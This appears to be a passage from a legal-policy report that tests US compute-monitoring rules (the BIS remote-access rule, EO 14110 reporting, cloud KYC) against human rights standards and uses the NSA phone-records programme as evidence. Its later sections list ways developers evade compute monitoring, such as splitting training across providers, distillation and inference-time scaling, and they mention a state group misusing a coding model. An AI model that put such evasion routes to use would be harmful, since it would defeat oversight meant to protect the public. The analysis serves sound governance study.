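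The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes most of this route. This interim final rule took effect on 19 November 2026, though the public can still comment on it. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to give significant computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. Data centres that already served such companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The Bureau decides applications case by case.

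Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12,000,000 aggregate total processing performance (TPP). TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For an H100 working on 16-bit numbers, this gives:

TPP of one H100 = 990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

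This is a limit on capacity, unlike a training-compute threshold, which counts the operations in a whole run. It is also low, since 760 H100s would need about 14 years for a run of 10^26 FLOP at the 30% efficiency that Sastry and colleagues assume. The laboratory with 20,000 chips has 26 times the limit, while the researcher with eight chips and the newspaper with 64 are far below it.

Small customers may still have to answer questions about where they are headquartered. In the preamble, BIS describes computing power supplied to "an entity" in one passage and to "companies" in another, which leaves unclear whether the limit applies to each covered customer or to all of them combined. If it applies to all of them combined, an operator must know where even its small customers are headquartered to calculate the total. Morrison Foerster also notes that the limit applies across linked data centres,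 and names the method of aggregation as a key issue for public comments.

To be sure of complying, an operator has to establish:

- where each customer has its headquarters, and who its ultimate parent is;
- whether persons in the listed countries own or control the customer, directly or indirectly;
- how much capacity the customer can use, including at linked sites;
- whether the customer resells capacity, since the rule covers indirect access;
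- whether any of this has changed since the chips arrived.

Not asking is risky because "knowledge" in US export law includes awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer it when someone deliberately avoids the facts. The duty also applies to later owners of the hardware. Similarly, an earlier condition, set by a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, requires companies that receive certain chips in China to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks to keep out unauthorised remote users.

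The exemption for commercial recommender systems could require more sensitive information than the rule itself. BIS excludes these systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, because they do not pose the same threat. An operator can know where a customer is headquartered without knowing anything about its computing, but to rely on this exemption, the operator needs to know what the chips are doing. The customer can declare its purpose, or the operator can check by classifying the workload.

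The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for diversion. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. Of the five countries, only Brazil has accepted the jurisdiction of an international human rights court, and that court does not hear claims from companies.

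### Is headquarters a fair criterion?

The Chinese government objects to the rule on grounds other than privacy. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson who accused the United States of long-arm jurisdiction and of stretching the idea of national security. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry complained of interference in normal trade between Chinese and other companies. Both statements concern the interests of states and companies, whereas a human rights lawyer would ask whether the rule discriminates against people because of their origin.

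International law offers only limited support for that claim. The Covenant's guarantee of equality protects individuals. In *Qatar v. United Arab Emirates* (2021), the International Court of Justice held that "national origin" in the UN convention against racial discrimination does not include current nationality, and that the convention does not protect companies as such. The European Court of Human Rights requires "very weighty reasons" for differences based only on a person's nationality. The US rule, however, depends on where a company and its parent are run from, so a Chinese citizen who founds a company in London does not trigger the licence requirement merely because of her nationality.

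The security rationale is serious. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) fears that models trained on rented chips could support espionage, cyberattacks and the development of weapons of mass destruction. US law already required a licence to send the chips themselves to companies with headquarters in the listed countries, and a ban on buying achieves little if the buyer can rent the same chips. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop this evasion. The location of a company's headquarters also indicates who can give it orders. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges Chinese organisations to assist state intelligence work, and a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore may find it hard to refuse its parent. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which was never enforced,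 had already sorted companies by headquarters and ultimate parent, as Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) shows.

The test's weakness is its imprecise fit. It covers a Chinese-owned drug company with no military ties, but not a company that comes from an unlisted country and secretly works for a Chinese agency. In 2004, judges in the House of Lords objected to a similar mismatch in a law that allowed the indefinite detention of foreign terrorism suspects but not British ones. They found the law disproportionate and discriminatory because some British suspects posed the same threat, and the European Court of Human Rights agreed in 2009. Detention is far graver than a licence requirement for rented chips, so a court would tolerate a much looser fit here. Case-by-case licensing also gives the drug company a chance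 to show that it is harmless, provided BIS actually considers the individual facts.

A government can therefore defend a test based on where a customer is headquartered if its aim is to keep computing power from rival states. The test would be much harder to defend if the aim were to find dangerous AI projects in general, because an American or French laboratory can also lose control of a model or sell it to a criminal. A test based on what customers do would treat them more equally, but an operator would have to look more closely at customers' work to apply it.

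## Legality, foreseeability and aim of the rules

Legality, which the European Convention expresses as "in accordance with the law", requires a basis in domestic law, public access to that law, and enough precision for people to foresee its effect. The European Court of Human Rights worked out these conditions in two British cases. These conditions do not bind the United States, but by analogy they are useful for checking the monitoring rules that the US government issued or proposed in 2023 and 2024.

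### From Sunday Times to Malone

*Sunday Times v. the United Kingdom* (1979) concerned a newspaper article on thalidomide, a drug that had caused severe birth defects. Families were suing the company that had sold it in Britain, and the English courts banned the article as contempt of court. Contempt was then largely judge-made law, but the European Court accepted that unwritten rules can be "law" if citizens can find out which ones apply to them and can foresee, "if need be with appropriate advice", what their actions may lead to. It required only reasonable foresight, because very rigid rules cannot keep pace with events. The Court found that English contempt law met this standard, but it ruled for the newspaper because the ban was not necessary.

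Foreseeability has a different meaning for secret surveillance, because police do not warn suspects before tapping their phones. In *Malone v. the United Kingdom* (1984), an antique dealer on trial for handling stolen goods had learned that the police had intercepted his calls on a minister's warrant. The Court held that the law must make clear to everyone in what circumstances and on what conditions the authorities may intercept calls, and must limit officials' discretion, but need not let a person predict when the police will listen. English law failed this test because nobody could say with reasonable certainty which parts of the practice were binding rules and which the government could change at will.

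The Court reached the same result for call records. The Post Office gave them to the police on request, although no law required it to, and no rule governed when it could do so. This suggests that a state cannot avoid the need for a law by asking compute providers to hand over customers' usage records voluntarily. The analogy is imperfect because the Post Office, unlike Amazon, was a public body.

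The precision the Court requires of a law also depends on who must obey it. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager convicted of selling products reserved for pharmacies complained that the legal definition of a medicine was too vague. The Court disagreed, partly because it expects people in business to take advice and weigh the risks of what they do. It would reject the same complaint from a large cloud company, but might accept it from a student who rents one chip.

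The first of the 13 Principles is stricter about form than the European Court, which accepts regulations and even case law as "law". Under this Principle, the law must be a "publicly available legislative act", and the public must be able to take part in its periodic review. An executive order could therefore satisfy the Convention's test but fail the Principles' test, unless the statute behind it was itself clear.

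### The reports on models and clusters

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, relied on different statutes for different reports. For reports from AI developers and owners of large clusters, it used the Defense Production Act of 1950, which the Mercatus Center describes as a Cold War-era law for ensuring the nation's defence. The relevant passage, reproduced in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), lets the president demand reports and inspect premises as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the Act. It also covers studies of whether US industry can support national defence. A person reading only that passage could not have foreseen a duty to report the training of a language model.

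The order supplied the missing precision. In the text printed in the Federal Register (2023), the duty applied, until the Commerce Department set other conditions, to:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if its data were mainly biological sequences;
- any cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second and an internal network faster than 100 gigabits per second.

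At 990 trillion operations per second for each Nvidia H100, the second limit is about 101,000 chips. The laboratory in the earlier example, with 20,000 chips and a run of 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, would have been below both limits and could have worked that out before it started. Developers above the limit had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights and how they protected them. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful.

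On 26 January 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. In September it proposed requiring companies to email it every quarter about any training run above 10^26 operations, or any large cluster, that they planned for the next six months. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies were over the reporting thresholds, all of them well-resourced.

BIS specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. Without this rule, two laboratories could have reported totals for the same run that differed by a factor of two. But BIS did not specify the bit length of the numbers. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a cluster of 70,000 would be under the limit if measured in 16-bit operations and over it if measured in 8-bit operations. BIS could close this small gap with a sentence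 of guidance.

The questions that followed a notification were much less predictable. A company would have 30 days to answer BIS's questions, which had to cover the topics in the order but "may not be limited to" them. The last topic was any other information about safety or about national security risks. A developer could tell in advance that it would have to answer, but not what it would have to disclose. This would be the weakest part of the proposal under *Malone*, because the text did so little to limit officials' discretion.

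### "Potential capabilities"

For cloud providers, Biden used emergency powers over dealings with foreigners. In a message printed as the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*, he told Congress that malicious cyber activity remained "an unusual and extraordinary threat". The Bureau of Industry and Security published the resulting draft rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), on 29 January. It would require US providers to verify their foreign customers and report any transaction that "results or could result" in a foreigner training a "large AI model with potential capabilities" usable for malicious cyber activity. Each report would be due within 15 days and include the customer's name, address, payment details and IP addresses, and the estimated size and dates of the training run.

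Under the draft definition, a model had to meet two conditions:

1. It met the technical conditions of a "dual-use foundation model", or had other "technical parameters of concern".
2. It had capabilities that could help with malicious cyber activity, which included finding software flaws, tricking people into giving access and generating misinformation.

A dual-use foundation model was, roughly, a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at dangerous tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. BIS did not define "technical parameters of concern" but planned to publish the technical conditions later, in what it called interpretive rules.

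Suppose a company in São Paulo rents 2,000 H100s for 30 days to train a model that answers customers' emails in Portuguese. The provider can estimate from its billing data that the training uses at most about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP at 30% efficiency, about 65 times below 10^26. It does not know how many parameters the model has. A model that writes emails to customers can also write fraudulent ones. Under the definition's wording, the provider might have to report its customer, although a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would clearly exempt this training run.

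The customer would know the model's design, but nobody can be sure what a model will do before training it. BIS recognised this in an example in which a US company agrees to train a model for a foreign client, and the model does not qualify at first. Once training is under way, "new insights about the model's capabilities" give the company reason to think that it qualifies, and the company must then report the client.

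A violation could have cost a provider $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and a wilful one could have led to 20 years in prison. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, as it does in the remote-access rule of November 2026. A cautious provider would therefore have reported too much, and customers who posed no danger would have lost their privacy because of the vague wording.

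The definition was a little less open than it looks, however. Until the Commerce Department decided otherwise, the executive order treated a model as having the relevant capabilities if it needed more than 10^26 operations and a cluster of the size described above. BIS also described its future technical conditions as a binding interpretation of the phrase, which suggests that a number would eventually have replaced the loose wording. But BIS left the default out of its draft, and it wrote that a model meeting the conditions would count without adding that no other model would. It could have removed most of the doubt by including the order's number and saying that only models meeting the conditions would count.

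### Objections and the government's reasons

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), an American digital rights group, supported the aim of stopping foreign hackers from exploiting US servers. But it doubted that any large model would fall outside the phrase, since almost all can generate text or images for a scam. The law firm Morrison Foerster also warned in *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that the definition could cover all sufficiently large models.

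The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents cloud, hosting and domain-name companies, predicted that providers would have to treat every job involving a foreign customer and an AI model as reportable. It argued that its members cannot see what their customers run, and that even if they could, most would not have the staff to judge a model's abilities. It asked BIS to let providers rely on a customer's own certification. This would have protected the provider, but the customer would still have had to interpret the phrase.

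The coalition also objected to the interpretive rules. US agencies can usually issue such rules without first asking for public comment, because the rules are supposed to explain existing duties, not create new ones. But these rules would have determined who had to report. The Principles' call for public participation supports this objection.

Another objection was that the reporting duty conflicted with the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which bars companies that offer computing services to the public from giving customer records to the government without a subpoena, court order or warrant. The Center for Democracy & Technology argued that routine reports fit none of the Act's exceptions, and that a general emergency statute cannot override this more specific one. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition that works on privacy and free expression in the technology sector, raised the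 same conflict in its *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024). If they were right, the duty would fail the first condition of legality however clearly BIS defined the models, because an interference that breaks domestic law is not in accordance with the law.

In a letter published by CCIA (2024), eleven trade associations asked the government to explain how the two laws fit together and to move the AI reports into a separate rule, perhaps limited to countries of concern. They added that providers do not readily have some of the required information, such as a customer's training and cybersecurity practices.

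The identity checks had a less visible effect on Americans. The draft required providers to verify only foreigners, but a provider has to establish who is foreign. The Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that a driving licence does not prove US status, so providers might ask Americans for a passport or green card and keep copies in case of an audit. It worried about journalists and dissidents, among others. The Global Network Initiative feared harm to civil society groups around the world, because large stores of personal data attract hackers and government demands.

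The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had serious reasons for acting. Foreign hackers rent American servers, attack, and move to new ones before investigators can identify them, and resellers abroad may not know who their customers are. BIS left the technical conditions for later because AI was developing fast, and it asked for comments on the definition and on warning signs that could create a presumption that a model was covered. It announced the draft as an effort to clarify the requirements in line with how industry understood cloud services. These are fair reasons to keep a numerical threshold out of a statute, but they do little to justify publishing a draft without one when the president had already supplied it.

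### What became of the rules

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Neither proposal had become a final rule by then, and the Commerce Department does not appear to have finalised or formally withdrawn either since. The revocation removed the presidential instruction behind the developer reports and the cloud reports on training runs. As the law firm DWT notes, the customer checks also rested on an order Trump had issued in January 2021. The revocation therefore did not by itself end that part of the plan.

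A newer order, number 14409, instead expands voluntary national-security oversight of advanced models and stops short of licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A developer that volunteers facts about its own model has little basis for a complaint under the human rights test. If a cloud provider volunteered facts about its customers, however, the situation would resemble the Post Office's disclosure of call records in *Malone*.

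### Executive rules or statutes

Defenders of executive rules can point out that a president can issue a rule quickly, put an exact number in it and change the number as chips improve, while legislatures are slow and often settle on vague words. The 2023 executive order supports their case, because the Defense Production Act was vague and the executive told laboratories where the threshold was.

Speed can make rules less foreseeable, though. On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the published AI Diffusion Rule and that it planned to rescind it. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, was still examining the legal status of that step in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). A company that had read only the published rule would have prepared for duties that the government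 did not intend to enforce. In March 2026 the department withdrew a draft rule on worldwide permits for AI chips, and the official notice gave no details, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). This was not a failure of legality, because a draft is not binding, but it did little to help companies plan.

A monitoring law has to bind officials as well as companies. A compute threshold determines when a company must report, and it matters little if an agency revises it every year with proper notice. But limits on which records officials may collect and how they may use them give much less protection if the same officials can rewrite them. This was the problem with the British practice in *Malone*. The safest arrangement would put those limits in a statute and set the threshold in a regulation open to public comment. The European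 Court might accept binding regulations for both, but the Principles would not.

### Safety, advantage and mixed aims

A clear law must also pursue a legitimate aim. Preventing a mass-casualty attack easily qualifies, but commercial advantage is harder to defend. The aims listed in Article 8(2) include "the economic well-being of the country", which covers tax collection, and a government could argue that it also covers a strong AI industry. But taxes pay for public services, whereas using a foreign customer's records to help domestic companies compete mainly benefits those companies. The Principles call for a "predominantly important legal interest", which would be hard to show. Since 2022, a US executive order has barred the country's spies from collecting foreign trade secrets to give American companies a competitive edge.

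Strategic advantage falls between the two. Keeping advanced AI from a hostile army is a security aim, but leading the world market is not obviously one. In 2024 France's AI Commission complained that Biden's order reinforced American dominance by slowing AI development abroad (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024, *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*).

Through the September proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted to learn whether models could help someone build a biological weapon, and whether hackers could steal or disable them. It also wanted to know how many US companies were building large models, so that the government could decide whether to "stimulate development". In a statement on the proposal, BIS cited both protection against misuse and "furthering America's technological leadership". The aims were mixed partly because the proposal relied on the Defense Production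 Act, which is about industrial capacity. BIS therefore had to present even the danger of biological weapons as something the defence industry should prepare for.

Mixed aims do not in themselves make a rule unlawful. Article 18 of the Convention forbids using permitted restrictions for other ends, but in *Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017) the European Court held that a hidden improper purpose breaches the article only if that purpose predominates. A genuine safety rule would therefore not be unlawful just because it had a side benefit for American industry.

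If the government may rely on two aims at once, it can justify rejecting almost any less intrusive measure that a court considers. An official who wants to prevent an attack needs the red-team results on biological weapons for each model, while one who wants to measure the industry's capacity could manage with an annual total that names no company. With both aims available, the government can reject the annual total because it would not stop an attack, and then give the detailed reports to the officials who plan industrial policy.

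Mixed aims also distort the weighing of benefit against harm, because the prospect of mass deaths can seem to justify collecting data that only serves trade. The Court of Justice of the EU guards against this by ranking aims. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it allowed states to order the retention of everyone's phone and internet traffic data only to counter a serious threat to national security, and only for a limited time. In 2022, in an Irish murder case, it added that police may not use data retained for that purpose to investigate crime, even serious crime. By analogy, a compute-monitoring law should name the aim for each kind of record and bar officials from using the record for anything else. The September draft protected companies' answers from publication but did not limit how officials could use them.

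## Whether the monitoring works: effectiveness as part of necessity

A compute-monitoring law can be clear, public and aimed at preventing mass deaths, and still do nothing to prevent them. The human rights test rules out such a law by a short argument:

1. A state may interfere with a right only if the interference is necessary for a legitimate aim.
2. A measure that does not help to achieve its aim cannot be necessary for it, because the state would lose nothing by dropping it.
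3. The state bears the burden of showing that the measure helps.
4. If the state cannot show this, the measure fails, however grave the danger.

Hardly anyone disputes the second premise. The third is harder to apply because it doesn't specify how much a measure must help or what counts as proof. OHCHR's "some chance" standard is easy to meet. The 9/11 Commission wanted the US government to explain that a power "actually materially enhances security". Medine (2014), in *Statement of David Medine*, repeated this demand to Congress as chairman of the agency that reviews US counterterrorism programmes, and added that a programme that seriously harms privacy requires "a strong showing of efficacy". Neither American standard comes from a court. One way to reconcile them with OHCHR's is to require more evidence for more intrusive measures, so that a register of data centres needs less evidence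 than a log of every customer's chip use.

Secrecy makes it difficult to show that monitoring works, because the agency that runs a programme usually holds all the evidence about it and wants to keep the programme. Even an honest agency will find this difficult when the events it is trying to prevent are rare. If someone attempts an AI-assisted attack once every 20 years on average, about three-quarters of five-year periods will pass without an attempt even if nobody monitors anything. Five quiet years are therefore very weak evidence that monitoring works.

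### The 54 plots

The US National Security Agency's (NSA) bulk collection of telephone records has had the most thorough public test of this kind. From late 2001 the agency collected records whether or not it suspected the people concerned, and from 2006 it did so under orders from a secret court. Phone companies handed over the numbers, time and length of nearly every call, but not the content, and the agency kept the records for five years.

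An analyst who had reasonable suspicion that a number was linked to terrorism could look up every number it had been in contact with, then those numbers' contacts, and then their contacts. If each number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, one search would reach about a million numbers.

Snowden's leak exposed the programme in June 2013. The NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, defended it that month, saying that it and a second programme, which targeted foreigners' internet use, had foiled some 50 terrorist plots worldwide, including one against the New York Stock Exchange (Dozier, 2013, *NSA director defends surveillance, says Wall Street plot foiled*).

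ProPublica's *How the NSA’s Claim on Thwarted Terrorist Plots Has Spread* reports that Alexander usually said the programmes had "contributed to our understanding" of 54 events, including 42 plots and 12 cases of support for terrorists, such as funding. But an agency slideshow bearing his name credited the surveillance with foiling 54 plots or attacks. At least six members of Congress, three television networks, the *New York Times* and President Obama made similar statements.

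In October, Patrick Leahy, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, pressed Alexander on the phone records alone. Alexander conceded that they had foiled one or perhaps two plots, according to The Washington Times (2013).

### What the phone records contributed

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (2014), which Medine chaired, had access to the classified files. Analysts had used the phone records in only 12 of the 54 events. For each of the 12, the Board asked what the records had added and whether investigators could have obtained the same information with an ordinary request about one suspect's number.

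In seven cases the records added or confirmed details about people the authorities already knew, and in nearly all of these the FBI had the same information from other sources. In five cases the records indicated that a foreign suspect or plot had no contacts in the United States. They helped to identify one unknown suspect. The records did not directly contribute to discovering or disrupting a plot in any of the cases.

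Officials often cited the 2009 plan to bomb the New York subway. The NSA discovered it by reading emails in which someone urgently asked an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan how to mix explosives. The FBI identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, and followed him to New York. The phone records supplied only a previously unknown number for an accomplice whom the FBI already knew about and arrested months later. In the Stock Exchange case, which Alexander had singled out, internet surveillance led to the plotters, and the phone records duplicated what the FBI had found by other means.

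The one newly identified suspect was Basaaly Moalin of San Diego, whose phone number had been in indirect contact with a number in Somalia that the NSA was tracking. A court convicted him and three others in 2013 of sending money to al-Shabaab, a Somali terrorist group. The Board doubted that the NSA had needed everyone's records to find him, since it already had the Somali number and could have traced its contacts. The FBI had also investigated him before. A federal appeals court reviewed the case in 2020 and wrote that officials' public statements about the role of the phone records did not match the classified record.

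The Board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome. Three of its five members recommended ending the programme. They also found it paradoxical that the records could reveal a great deal about innocent people yet had not proved useful for finding terrorists. The same could be true of compute usage records. Records that expose a newspaper's source may be useless for finding a dangerous AI project, so a government cannot infer that monitoring works from how much it reveals.

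### The successor programme

In 2015 Congress replaced bulk collection with a narrower programme. The phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could obtain those within two steps of a court-approved number. The programme cost about $100 million between 2015 and 2019, and the NSA shut it down before the law authorising it expired in March 2020.

In its 2020 report, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board counted 15 intelligence reports from the programme, at an average cost of almost $7 million each. Only two gave the FBI information it did not already have. The FBI vetted a person after one of them and took no further action, and it opened an investigation after the other.

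Two members of the Board, Aditya Bamzai and Jane Nitze, blamed changes in technology more than the NSA. Terrorists had moved to chat apps and encrypted messages, so the programme could no longer have detected the contacts it was created to find. They still defended the method, because a two-step search can reveal that a suspect and a terrorist leader are communicating through a go-between whom nobody suspects. Investigators who see only the suspect's own calls would miss that connection. Their example shows that the method can work in principle, but the 15 reports are evidence that it rarely did in practice.

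The narrower programme was also less intrusive, but this did not make it more useful. A compute law that protects privacy well would still need separate evidence that its monitoring works.

### What would count as evidence for compute monitoring

A government that monitors compute could gather better evidence than the NSA had, because a large training run leaves physical traces that an authority can check against its records.

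The Board's method would mean counting only the runs that the authority could not have learned about in a less intrusive way, for example from press releases or a register of facilities. Counting every run the authority detects would be easiest, but that number can mislead, because the authority learns little when a well-known laboratory reports a model it has already announced.

Runs that the authority misses are harder to count, but it can estimate them by comparing two independent lists. Suppose training-run reports reveal 12 large runs in a year, electricity data point to 10, and 8 runs are on both lists. The reports caught 8 of the 10 runs that the electricity data found, or 80%. If they caught 80% of all runs, there were 15 in total. The two lists together contain 14, so about one run is on neither. This estimate is probably too low, because a developer who hides a run from one list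 will try to hide it from the other. The authority could also pay a team to rent chips under a false name, disguise a training run and see whether anyone notices.

Even perfect detection prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. After each report, an authority should record what it did, such as warning a laboratory that its model weights were poorly protected, and whether it would have done so without the report. A log written at the time is much harder to inflate than a list that officials compile after a scandal, as they did with the 54 events.

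No government has published evidence of this kind. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, observes that the US order of 2023 showed that officials could administer compute reports, but not that the reports were accurate or complete when those filing them had a reason to cheat. The EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' own figures, and none has built an independent technical way to check them.

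### False alarms

When dangerous projects are rare, even a check that seems accurate can flag mostly harmless customers. Suppose cloud providers have 100,000 customers, five of whom run dangerous projects. An automated check detects 95% of dangerous projects and wrongly flags 1% of harmless customers. The authority can run it on everyone or only on the 200 largest customers. Assume for now that all five customers with dangerous projects are among those 200.

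| | All 100,000 customers | The 200 largest |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous projects | 5 | 5 |
| Harmless customers | 99,995 | 195 |
| Correct alarms (95% of dangerous projects) | about 5 | about 5 |
| False alarms (1% of harmless customers) | about 1,000 | about 2 |
| Chance that an alarm is correct | about 0.5% | about 70% |

The check is equally accurate in both columns. If it covers everyone, investigators clear about 200 harmless customers for each dangerous one they find, and each investigation may expose a customer's code or data. If it covers only the largest customers, most alarms are correct. To get as few as two false alarms from all 100,000 customers, the check would have to wrongly flag just one in 50,000 harmless customers.

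The narrow check cannot find a dangerous project outside the 200. If two of the five dangerous projects use too few chips to be in that group, the authority will miss both, however good its software is. Even if all five are in the group, there is a 23% chance that the check misses at least one.

The assumed accuracy is also generous. The classifier that Heim and colleagues cite also reached 95%, but it recognised types of model, not dangerous projects. Ansari found no published study of how often monitoring based on electricity use raises false alarms.

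The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) explains that searching large databases for suspicious patterns had worked well against consumer fraud but helped less against terrorism, because so little is known about which patterns indicate a terrorist. A large training run has a recognisable pattern, but a dangerous project may look the same as a harmless one, and there are no past AI catastrophes on which to train a classifier to tell them apart.

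### What compute monitoring can miss

Developers can avoid detection by splitting a training run among several providers. If a run of 10^26 FLOP is divided equally among ten, each provider sees only 10^25 FLOP. According to Ansari, classifiers become less accurate when training is spread over several providers, and nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. Billing records also leave out developers who own their chips.

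Distant sites exchange results slowly, which limits this kind of evasion. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on machines on three continents, but the training used only about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10^26. An authority could detect split runs by adding up each customer's use across all providers, but it would need a shared database of customers, which is more intrusive than separate records.

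More efficient training methods create another gap. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take an eighth of that in three years. An authority that looks only for runs above 10^26 FLOP would notice the first developer to reach that ability and miss most of those who follow. Ansari also lists distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, as a way to stay below a threshold.

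*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes how users can make a finished model more capable without further training by giving it more computing time for each answer. With one such technique, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters performed about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini.

Tools can have a similar effect. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such system to find a previously unknown software flaw that attackers could exploit. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate system for misuse around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Records of training runs could not have exposed the group, because it used a model Anthropic had already trained.

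Goemans and colleagues accept that rules for developers remain useful, but want governments to add others, including oversight of how cloud companies run models for customers. Running a model takes chips, as training does, so heavy use appears in billing records. But an attacker's use may look just like that of a company answering customers' emails, and an authority would have to look at content to tell them apart. As with the phone records, a programme designed around one technology can lose its value when people adopt another.

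Engineers have proposed chips that count their own operations and resist tampering, which could close some of these gaps. Ansari cites an estimate that the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that another four years would pass before enough were in use. A government therefore cannot rely on them to show that a rule works now.

By analogy with *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), these gaps would probably not make compute monitoring fail the adequacy test in European law, even if some developers evade it. In that case, the Court of Justice of the EU considered a duty on phone and internet companies to retain everyone's traffic data. It accepted that criminals could use other or anonymous means of communication, but held that this only limited the measure's usefulness and did not make it inappropriate. The Court still struck the measure down because the interference went further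 than was strictly necessary.

How well training-run reports pass the effectiveness test depends on the government's aim. They are a plausible way to learn what large, cooperative laboratories are building and to ask them about it before release, but a poor way to find a small group that is hiding. A government that justifies the reports by the danger from hidden groups has to show that the reports can reveal such groups, and the evidence so far suggests that they usually could not.

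### Deterrence and early warning

Defenders of monitoring reply that counting what it catches leaves out its main benefits. A speed camera can slow traffic without producing many fines. Rachel Brand, one of two dissenters on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in 2014, argued that a preventive programme should be judged over a longer term. She thought the phone records were useful mainly because analysts could search them immediately if a large plot emerged. The other dissenter, Elisebeth Collins Cook, thought the majority had focused too much on foiled attacks. Information that lets investigators drop a false lead is also valuable, since it frees them to pursue a real one and spares an innocent person further investigation.

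Officials made a similar case to the Board, comparing the programme to a burglar alarm, which is worth having even if nobody has broken in yet. The majority answered that there had already been terrorist plots. The programme had given no warning of the subway plot, the attempt to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 or the failed car bomb in Times Square in 2010.

Brand's argument relied heavily on the September 2001 attacks. A future hijacker had called an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego, and officials argued that bulk records would have revealed where he was. The majority replied that the NSA already knew the safe house's number and could have asked phone companies for records of calls to it. The CIA also knew that he had a US visa and had failed to tell the FBI.

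Deterrence is a stronger argument for monitoring compute than it was for collecting phone records, because a reporting duty has to be public, while a secret programme can hardly deter people who do not know about it. A company that expects questions may test its model more carefully or protect the weights better. Monitoring could plausibly give early warning too, because a large training run takes months and an official who hears of it at the start has time to act.

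But a government cannot treat every quiet year as proof of deterrence, because then no result could count against the programme. Deterrence should have effects that an authority can measure. A rule that discourages dangerous projects should reduce their number everywhere, whereas one that only drives them away will lower rentals from covered providers while chip sales and electricity use rise at sites outside the rule. An authority could also compare how well laboratories protect their models before and after the duty takes effect. Even the dissenters wanted checks of this sort. Brand called for formal reviews at regular intervals, and Cook asked the intelligence agencies to develop measures of what each programme achieves.

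## Lessons from anti-money-laundering reporting

No government has published evidence on how well compute monitoring works, but anti-money-laundering rules have a record of about fifty years. These rules require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious ones to the state. Egan and Heim modelled their know-your-customer (KYC) scheme for compute providers on them, and Microsoft has called for something similar. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also draws on money-laundering controls, for a plan that would let governments halt very large training runs.

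### How the bank rules work

To launder money is to hide that it came from crime. The rules against it differ between countries, but most have these parts:

1. *Identification.* The bank verifies who a customer is. If the customer is a company, the bank also looks for its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it.
2. *Risk scoring.* The bank rates each customer by such things as country, line of business and use of cash. Those with high scores have to answer more questions, for instance about where their money comes from.
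3. *Monitoring.* Software looks for transactions that do not fit what the bank knows about the customer.
4. *Reporting.* Some reports depend only on an amount. A US bank must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, however innocent they look. Others depend on the bank's own suspicion.
5. *Analysis.* A government office called a financial intelligence unit (FIU) collects the reports and passes the useful ones to the police. The American one is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN).
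6. *Secrecy.* The bank may not tell a customer that it has reported a suspicion, since a launderer who knew would move the money.
7. *Penalties.* The state can punish a bank that checks or reports too little.

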